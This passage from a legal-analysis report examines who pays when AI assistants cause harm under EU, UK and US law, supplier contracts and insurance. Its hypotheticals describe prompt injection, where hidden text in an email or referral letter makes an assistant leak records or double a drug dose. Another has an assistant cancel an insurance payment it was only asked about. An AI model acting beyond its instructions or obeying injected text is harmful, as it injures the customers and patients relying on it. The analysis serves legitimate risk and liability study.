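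Standing only gets the customers into court. They would then face at least three further obstacles:

- Duty and type of loss: many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did allow one in 2018, after hackers stole the data of about 62,000 current and former employees of the hospital group UPMC, but other states have refused.
- Breach: the customer must show what a reasonable bank would have done. For prompt injection this may be one of the easier steps, because national cyber agencies have published advice on limiting an agent's access.
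- Causation: a customer who suffers identity theft must link it to this leak. Many Americans' details have already leaked elsewhere, so a thief could have bought the same data from another source.

Some state statutes avoid part of this. California lets consumers claim fixed damages of roughly $100 to $800 each when poor security leads to the theft of narrow categories of data. These include medical information, but they include an account number only when it is stolen with a code or password that opens the account. A list of names and payments might not qualify.

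### Acts beyond the assistant's instructions

The third kind of harm involves no attacker. Suppose the bank also lets its assistant manage standing orders. Ms Rossi asks whether her monthly €45 payment to a home insurer is correct, and the assistant cancels it. The insurer ends her policy, a pipe bursts, and she pays €8,000 for repairs that the policy would have covered.

Her claim is against the bank, for breach of contract, and she wouldn't have to explain why the model cancelled the payment. EU payment law makes the bank liable for charges and interest that result from a payment it failed to make, and leaves further losses to national contract law. She would have to show that the €8,000 loss was a foreseeable result of the cancellation. It probably was, since the payment went to an insurer, but a court might reduce the award if she ignored two reminders.

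It would be a weak defence for the bank to say it never told the assistant to cancel anything, because the bank built the assistant and gave it the tool. In California, the bank couldn't use this defence in a civil claim. Since January 2026, state law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

English law reaches a similar result indirectly. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongs. According to Whittaker, this can't apply to an AI system's own actions, because only a person can commit a wrong. The employer can still be liable for a clerk who uses the system carelessly, or for its own carelessness in setting the system up.

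The law is less settled on whether an assistant can commit the bank to a new promise. Under ordinary agency law, a human agent binds a company when the company has authorised the act, or has led the other side to believe that it has. Software can't be a legal agent, but the same test is a useful guide. Most customers would assume that the bank has authorised its assistant's offer to waive a €300 fee, but a customer who types instructions that make the assistant agree to write off a €30,000 loan knows that the bank hasn't authorised it.

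Laws on electronic contracts partly follow this logic. Nearly every US state has a statute under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. Under an optional rule, the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it. The UK statement doesn't cover how AI systems form contracts.

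In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. One side wanted to cancel them as an obvious mistake. The court examined what the programmer had known when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and let the trades stand. This test works for a program that does exactly what someone wrote, but it would work badly for a language model, because nobody at the bank or the supplier chose the words of a particular reply.

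Whether an attacker was involved matters more for the companies further up the supply chain. As Whittaker summarises the statement, developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when bad actors misuse an AI system, unless it was obviously dangerous, but are likely to be liable for harm the system causes by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen the harm. Hiding an instruction in an email seems to count as misuse by a bad actor, which would make it harder to sue the supplier after an injection than after a plain error. The bank is less well protected, because it has a contract with its customers and has had ample warning of such emails.

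Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable unless the law develops. Both could be right, because more autonomy leaves fewer people to blame besides the developer but also makes a particular error harder to foresee and explain.

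The UK drafters think courts could draw inferences in the claimant's favour when the defendant failed to keep the relevant information. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the final version covers cases in which several parties' failures combine to cause one harm. A claimant may then need to show only that one party's failure "materially contributed" to the harm, even if nobody can prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without that failure. This could help someone harmed by a chain of agents from different companies.

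### An altered answer that injures a patient

Suppose hidden text in a referral letter causes a hospital's AI assistant to double the dose of a blood thinner in a draft reply. A nurse misses the change and sends the reply, and the patient suffers serious bleeding. The patient could sue the hospital, the maker of the assistant, or both.

The claim against the hospital is for negligence. A careful nurse would have compared the dose with the medication list, and the hospital is liable for its nurse's carelessness. If the hospital gave each nurse 200 drafts to approve in a shift, it may have been careless too. The patient can win on either ground without knowing anything about prompt injection.

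England may go further, because a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe is "non-delegable", so the hospital remains liable even if it hands the work to someone else. The UK statement gives the example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The patient would be in much the same position as under strict liability, where a defendant is liable without having been at fault.

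### How the Product Liability Directive reaches the maker

In the EU, the patient will also be able to claim against the maker without proving carelessness, but will have to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Many summaries say "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 moved the start by a day.

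Software is a product under the directive, whether the hospital installs it or uses it through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. An assistant that changes a dose because of text in a stranger's letter could well fail this test.

The attacker's role in the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient. The European Union's recitals describe almost exactly this case, in which someone exploits a security weakness in a product that was already less safe than the public could expect. The maker also can't avoid this liability by contract. A court can reduce the award only if the patient, or someone the patient is responsible for, was at fault, for example by ignoring a pharmacist's clear warning about the dose.

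The vendor of a ready-made assistant is a manufacturer, and the model supplier may also be liable as the manufacturer of a component. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the vendor's design of the whole product, such as letting the model set doses without a check. A hospital that builds an assistant for its own use is also a manufacturer, even if its services are publicly funded.

The maker would have at least two serious arguments. One is that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The assistant's draft reply is also text, but the assistant generated the wrong dose itself,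 while the newspaper only printed what an author had written. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The patient has the better argument, but no court has decided the point.

The court would probably look at the product as a whole when considering the other argument, that nobody is entitled to expect a model that always resists injection because experts agree that none exists. That may be true of the model, but the public can still expect a hospital assistant to include ordinary code that compares doses with the medication list.

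The directive also makes the defect easier to prove. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or its link to the injury is likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

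A maker can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence will rarely work for prompt injection, which specialists have discussed openly for years. The maker also usually can't argue that the defect appeared only after the sale if its own update or a missing security update caused it.

### Why the directive doesn't help the bank's customers

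The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. Among the bank's customers, Ms Rossi couldn't use it to recover the €400, and the 3,000 whose records were leaked couldn't use it to claim for the leak. The assistant didn't cause the burst pipe that damaged her home. It only cost her the insurance payment, which is a purely financial loss.

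There are a few marginal exceptions. If an assistant deleted a customer's private documents, the cost of restoring them could qualify. If a leak caused a medically certified illness, the customer might claim for it, though proving the cause would be difficult.

The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have helped the bank's customers more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for losses that product liability leaves out. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI system's output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. National law now decides most fault-based claims.

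### Which countries are ready

Member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had started, and thirteen, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker last updated in August 2026, also lists Lithuania as finished. Germany's bill had its first parliamentary reading in March (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, though Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the government still expected to meet the deadline.

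A directive doesn't normally create duties for private companies until a country writes it into national law. If a country is late in doing so, a patient there might have no claim against a software vendor under the new rules. The patient might still be able to rely on the directive against a public hospital that built its own assistant, because EU law sometimes allows this against public bodies. The patient might also be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

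National versions will also differ. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft omits the defence based on the state of knowledge, while Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries keep it. Eversheds Sutherland note that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

An assistant that a hospital bought in October 2026 falls under the old rules, which don't mention software. A later change could bring it under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change. Replacing the language model might count as a substantial modification if it adds a hazard that the original risk assessment didn't cover.

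In Great Britain, strict product liability still covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a surgical robot. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission proposed extending it to software and AI systems. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that the final report should follow late in 2027. Any new law would come after that. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September.

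### Should liability depend on fault?

The four harms above suggest that many scholars are partly right to assume that ordinary fault-based law can't cope with AI. They reason that nobody can fully predict or explain what a system will do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes this view as treating AI as uniquely disruptive. Courts don't need to understand a model to see that a lookup tool opened the wrong account or that a nurse didn't check a dose. But a claimant in a negligence case has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and can't do so when the operator took every reasonable precaution and the attack still worked.

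The argument for fault-based liability is that it rewards the precautions regulators want. A bank that limits its lookup tool is better off, both in court and with its supervisor, than one that doesn't. Fault-based liability also protects a supplier whose general-purpose model is used in a way the supplier couldn't foresee. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), arguing that it is the common law's most general and flexible claim.

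The European Union takes the opposite view of products. The directive's recitals call liability without fault "the sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. That is too strong, since the GDPR shares the risk of data leaks in another way. But there is a good economic argument for liability without fault when some risk remains after every reasonable precaution.

Suppose an assistant saves a bank €500,000 a year but causes leaks that no reasonable measure could prevent, and these leaks cost the bank's customers an average of €600,000 a year. Under negligence, the bank would pay nothing for the leaks and would keep the assistant, leaving the bank and its customers together €100,000 a year worse off. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay the €600,000, so it would drop or redesign the assistant. If the leaks cost only €100,000 a year, the bank would keep the assistant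 under either rule, but only strict liability would compensate the customers.

Strict liability works only if courts can measure the harm. They have long experience of valuing injuries, but the €100 for lost control of personal data is closer to a guess. If courts set damages too high, strict liability could stop a bank from using an assistant that does more good than harm. If they set damages too low, or hardly anyone claims, the bank will have little reason to change the assistant's design.

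Strict liability therefore seems best justified for injured patients. They can't inspect the software, money can't fully repair the harm, and the maker can include the cost of claims in its price. For leaked records, the GDPR's compromise is reasonable, because the bank holds the evidence and has to prove that its security was appropriate. But under that compromise, when a bank formally accepts the residual risk of prompt injection, its customers bear part of that risk without agreeing to it.

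## How do suppliers, services and insurers divide the loss?

When a bank's AI assistant leaks customers' records, the bank usually pays first and recovers little from its model supplier. Under their standard terms, suppliers owe at most about a year's fees and don't promise that a model will resist prompt injection. Insurance can cover much of the rest, but some insurers have begun to exclude losses that involve AI.

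### Why the service pays first

A contract between a bank and its model supplier binds only those two companies. If customers' records leak, the contract can't take away their claims against the bank, because they never agreed to it. It doesn't bind the bank's supervisor either, and under DORA the bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance. Similarly, a hospital's agreement with a supplier gives the supplier duties without removing the hospital's own.

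The contract can still shift some of the cost to the supplier afterwards. The supplier might owe damages for breaking a promise, or owe money under an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain claims or losses. But even with an unlimited indemnity, the bank would have to report the leak, write to its customers and answer to its supervisor. It would also have to pay investigators and lawyers long before an arbitrator decided what the supplier owed.

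### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 are alike on most points that matter to the bank.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fees the customer owes |
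| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, except in some cases such as gross negligence or a breach of OpenAI's security duties |
| Warranty | Service provided "as is" | Service matches its documentation, otherwise "as is" |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs, its data or prohibited uses | Claims about its applications, its content or uses that break the agreement |

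OpenAI has since replaced this agreement with a version that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows the same exceptions in the newer version, though other clauses may have changed. A large bank may be able to negotiate its own terms.

Neither company mentions prompt injection in its clauses on warranties and liability. The intellectual property indemnities cover claims that a model copied somebody's work, so they wouldn't help with leaked records. OpenAI's warranty might help if its documentation promised a certain level of resistance to attack. But a published attack success rate may not count as documentation, so a bank that relies on one should write it into the contract.

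Suppliers mostly secure their own servers and leave the customer to secure what the model can reach. OpenAI commits to security measures and provides an independent auditor's report once a year on request. Anthropic must protect customers' prompts with at least reasonable care. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* requires OpenAI to report personal data breaches without undue delay and give reasonable help, but the customer pays for any audit. A bank would probably have to add to these terms to get everything DORA requires for an important function.

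The bank may have to cover claims against its model supplier, because the supplier's terms can require customers to indemnify it. If the people whose records leaked sued OpenAI, the bank would probably have to cover the claim, because OpenAI's indemnity covers customer applications, such as the bank's assistant, and the liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims related to a customer's inputs. These include whatever the bank's software submits to the model, so they could include an email containing injected instructions. The bank wouldn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or the law.

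The bank can also bear the whole loss from a wrong answer. Anthropic requires its customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, but this warning may not protect the bank. The bank could owe Ms Rossi €400 for a wrong deadline and have no claim against the company whose model produced it.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

Google Cloud's terms are the most explicit about agents. The customer is "solely responsible" for what an agent does, which systems it can reach, and how closely people supervise it, with no exception for actions an attacker caused. The customer is also responsible for using, changing or switching off Google's safety filters. For products still in preview, Google accepts at most $25,000 in liability and advises customers not to process personal data, so the bank shouldn't run its assistant on a preview product.

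OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly make the user responsible for what its Dots and related agent features do, including any payments. These terms may not apply to an assistant that the bank builds itself, but the services agreement already makes the bank responsible for how it uses the model's output. Outside help doesn't necessarily shift responsibility away from the customer. According to SAMexpert, the customer is still responsible for testing an agent that Microsoft's consultants help build.

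Hospitals face stricter terms. Google forbids customers to use its generative AI services for clinical purposes, and OpenAI's service terms state that its services aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. In February 2025, Microsoft's online terms required customers to cover claims from "high-risk" uses, broadly those in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Customers had to cover these claims without limit, even if the claimant alleged that Microsoft had been negligent. A hospital whose assistant drafts replies about medicines should therefore check that its contract allows this use.

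### The €2 million leak

Suppose the earlier leak of 3,000 customers' records through the unrestricted lookup tool costs the bank €2 million:

- €1 million for the response, including investigators, lawyers, letters to customers and extra staff.
- €400,000 for customers' claims, made up of €100 for each customer and €100,000 in legal costs.
- €600,000 in fines.

The cap is €300,000, the amount the bank paid its model supplier in the previous year. The table shows how much the bank could recover for the same loss under each of three possible causes.

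| Cause of the leak | Most the bank is likely to recover | What remains before insurance |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email and an unrestricted lookup tool | Nothing | €2 million |
| The supplier breaks its security duties and exposes stored prompts | €300,000 | €1.7 million |
| The same exposure through gross negligence, under OpenAI's terms | €1.4 million | €600,000 |

In the case of the injected email, the bank would struggle to identify a promise that the supplier broke. The model followed the hidden instructions, but the supplier never guaranteed that it wouldn't, and the bank chose to give the model access to every account.

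If the supplier exposed the prompts, the bank would have to prove that the supplier broke a specific duty and that this caused the leak, and show how much the leak cost. Much of the evidence would be in the supplier's logs. An EU customer of Anthropic would have to argue the case before an arbitrator in Dublin. Even if the bank won, it would recover only 15% of its loss.

OpenAI's exception for indirect losses after a security breach does little to help the bank, because its direct losses, such as the cost of writing to customers, already exceed the cap. To recover more than the cap, the bank would have to prove gross negligence. Anthropic's terms have no exception for gross negligence, though the EU's Data Act may override a clause that limits liability for gross negligence in handling data if the supplier refused to negotiate it.

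Under the GDPR, a controller that has compensated people in full can also reclaim the share for which its processor was responsible. This could cover some of the €300,000 paid to customers, but not the response costs or the fines. It is unclear whether the contract's cap limits such a claim.

The table assumes the bank can't pass on its fines. Courts may refuse to let a company pass on a fine that punishes its own conduct. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket from recovering a competition penalty from its former directors and employees.

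A cap based on past fees is also lowest just after launch, when the bank knows least about the system. If the leak happened two months after launch, the cap would be about €50,000, the fees paid so far. The bank could ask for a fixed minimum or a separate, higher cap for data breaches. To cover the whole €2 million, the cap would have to be almost seven times the annual fees, and a supplier would probably charge more for that.

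### Why the cause is hard to divide

Lawyers often ask whether a loss would have happened without a particular cause. In the case of the injected email, the records would have stayed in the bank if the attacker hadn't sent it, if the model had ignored it, or if the lookup tool had opened only the sender's account. All three contributed to the loss, but this test doesn't show how to divide the €2 million.

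The attacker is most to blame but will almost certainly never pay, so the bank and supplier argue over the attacker's share of the loss as well as their own.

Experiments can help a little in dividing the loss. The bank could send the same email to the same model 200 times. If the model followed the email's instructions three times, the leak was partly bad luck. If another supplier's model never followed them, the bank could argue that its supplier's model was unusually weak, and the supplier could reply that the bank chose it. If the bank repeated the test with a restricted lookup tool, no other customer's record would leak, however often the model followed the instructions, and the bank would find this result the hardest to answer.

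The experiments work only if the supplier can still run the version involved and the bank has kept the original instructions and records.

### Which insurance policies pay

Insurance is likely to matter more to the bank than its claim against the supplier. Three kinds of policy are relevant, and their wording varies a lot.

| Policy | What it usually covers | The bank's leaked records | A wrong dose that a hospital nurse missed |
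|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security failures and privacy breaches | Probably pays for the response and customers' claims | Probably not, since many policies exclude physical injury |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in the insured's services | May pay customers' claims | Probably pays, as for other clinical errors |
| General liability | Injury, property damage and some harms from publishing | Probably pays little or nothing | Probably not, since it excludes professional services |

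National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* considers a similar hospital case, in which an AI note-taker invents a critical detail and the doctor misses it. The malpractice policy should pay, because the doctor made an ordinary mistake. Payment is less certain if the false note triggers a prescription without a human check. A cyber policy may not pay in either case, because insurers design these policies for security and privacy events, not isolated software errors.

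A policyholder might therefore be covered for a wrong answer if an attacker's injected instruction caused it, but not if the model invented it, because an injected instruction looks more like a security failure. However, if the cyber policy requires "unauthorised access", the insurer could argue that there was none because the assistant had permission to open the records. The same difficulty arises under DORA's reporting rules.

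Suppose the bank's cyber policy covers the response and the claims but not the fines, and the bank pays the first €250,000. After the injected email, the insurer would pay €1.15 million and the bank €850,000. If the supplier was at fault instead, an insurer that had paid could usually pursue the supplier in the bank's place, but the same cap would limit what it could recover.

The bank should assume it will pay the fines itself. Many cyber policies cover fines only where the law allows it. Italy bans insurance against administrative fines, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority bans firms from insuring against the fines it imposes. In the United States, the law varies by state and by the kind of penalty.

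### What the AI exclusions cover

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so a loss was often covered because nothing excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

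- CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

These exclusions would barely change the bank's coverage for the leak, because general liability insurance was unlikely to cover it anyway. They matter more to a company that sells a hospital assistant, because injured patients could bring claims against it.

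Exclusions in its other policies are a bigger concern for the bank. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Hamilton Select has a professional liability exclusion that applies to any generative AI the insured uses. Philadelphia Insurance has drafted a narrower exclusion for its technology and cyber policy that applies to content the insured creates for others with generative AI.

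An exclusion like Berkley's would lead the bank to argue two different causes for the same leak. It would blame the model to recover from its supplier, and the unrestricted lookup tool, which is ordinary software, to recover from its insurer. The supplier and the insurer could each quote what the bank had told the other. American courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, but no leading case has yet tested these exclusions.

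### How widely insurers use them

Nobody seems to have published a count of the insurers adopting the exclusions. Verisk's vice president of liability, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know the number. National Law Review reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt them, but filing only gives an insurer permission to use the wording. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

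Most predictions about AI exclusions come from lawyers who advise on insurance disputes, and warning clients is part of their business. Alana McMullin, one of these lawyers, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly in most kinds of policy, but that broad ones could drive customers away. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to directors' and professional policies. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) is more reassuring, and says many existing policies are likely to cover AI losses until the next renewal. The evidence shows strong interest from insurers, but not yet how many customers have lost cover.

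Besides excluding AI losses, insurers are setting lower limits for them or moving them into separate add-ons, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who address AI exclude it more often than they expressly cover it.

Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. Armilla, an insurance start-up, launched one through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It can pay for legal claims if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy is better suited to a chatbot whose answers get less accurate over time than to prompt injection, because a model that was open to an attack from the start has not got worse when the attack succeeds.

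Insurers are particularly worried that many customers could suffer losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by AI Central, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

Before renewing its cyber policy, the bank should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a leak caused by prompt injection. The bank should also describe its assistant accurately on the application, because an insurer that finds a serious omission may be able to cancel the policy when the bank makes a claim.

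### Should suppliers bear more?

The best argument for making suppliers pay more is that only they can change the model. A bank can't retrain it and may not know when it changes. An improvement by the supplier also protects all its customers. If it costs €10 million and the supplier has 10,000 business customers, that is €1,000 each, far less than any of them would spend on such work alone. Capping liability at one year's fees weakens the supplier's incentive to manage risks properly. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in the US government and the AI industry oppose a liability shield for developers because they think the threat of liability makes developers manage risks properly.

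The argument for leaving the loss with the bank is that the bank chooses what the model can reach. The same model and the same injected email could cause a strange reply at one bank and a leak of 3,000 records at another. A supplier usually can't see how a customer's tools are set up. If it had to pay for every successful injection, it would raise prices for everyone, so careful banks would pay for careless ones. Restricting the lookup tool might cost the bank €20,000 and would prevent nearly all of the €2 million loss. No available improvement to the model could guarantee that reduction.

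The bank bears more responsibility for the injected email, but that doesn't justify the same low liability cap when a supplier exposes stored prompts or replaces a model without the promised notice. The bank can do little to prevent either failure. It would be fairer for the supplier to bear most of those losses, up to a cap based on the potential harm rather than the price of the service. If a bank can win only one change to the standard terms, it should ask for a higher cap on the supplier's liability for its own security breaches.
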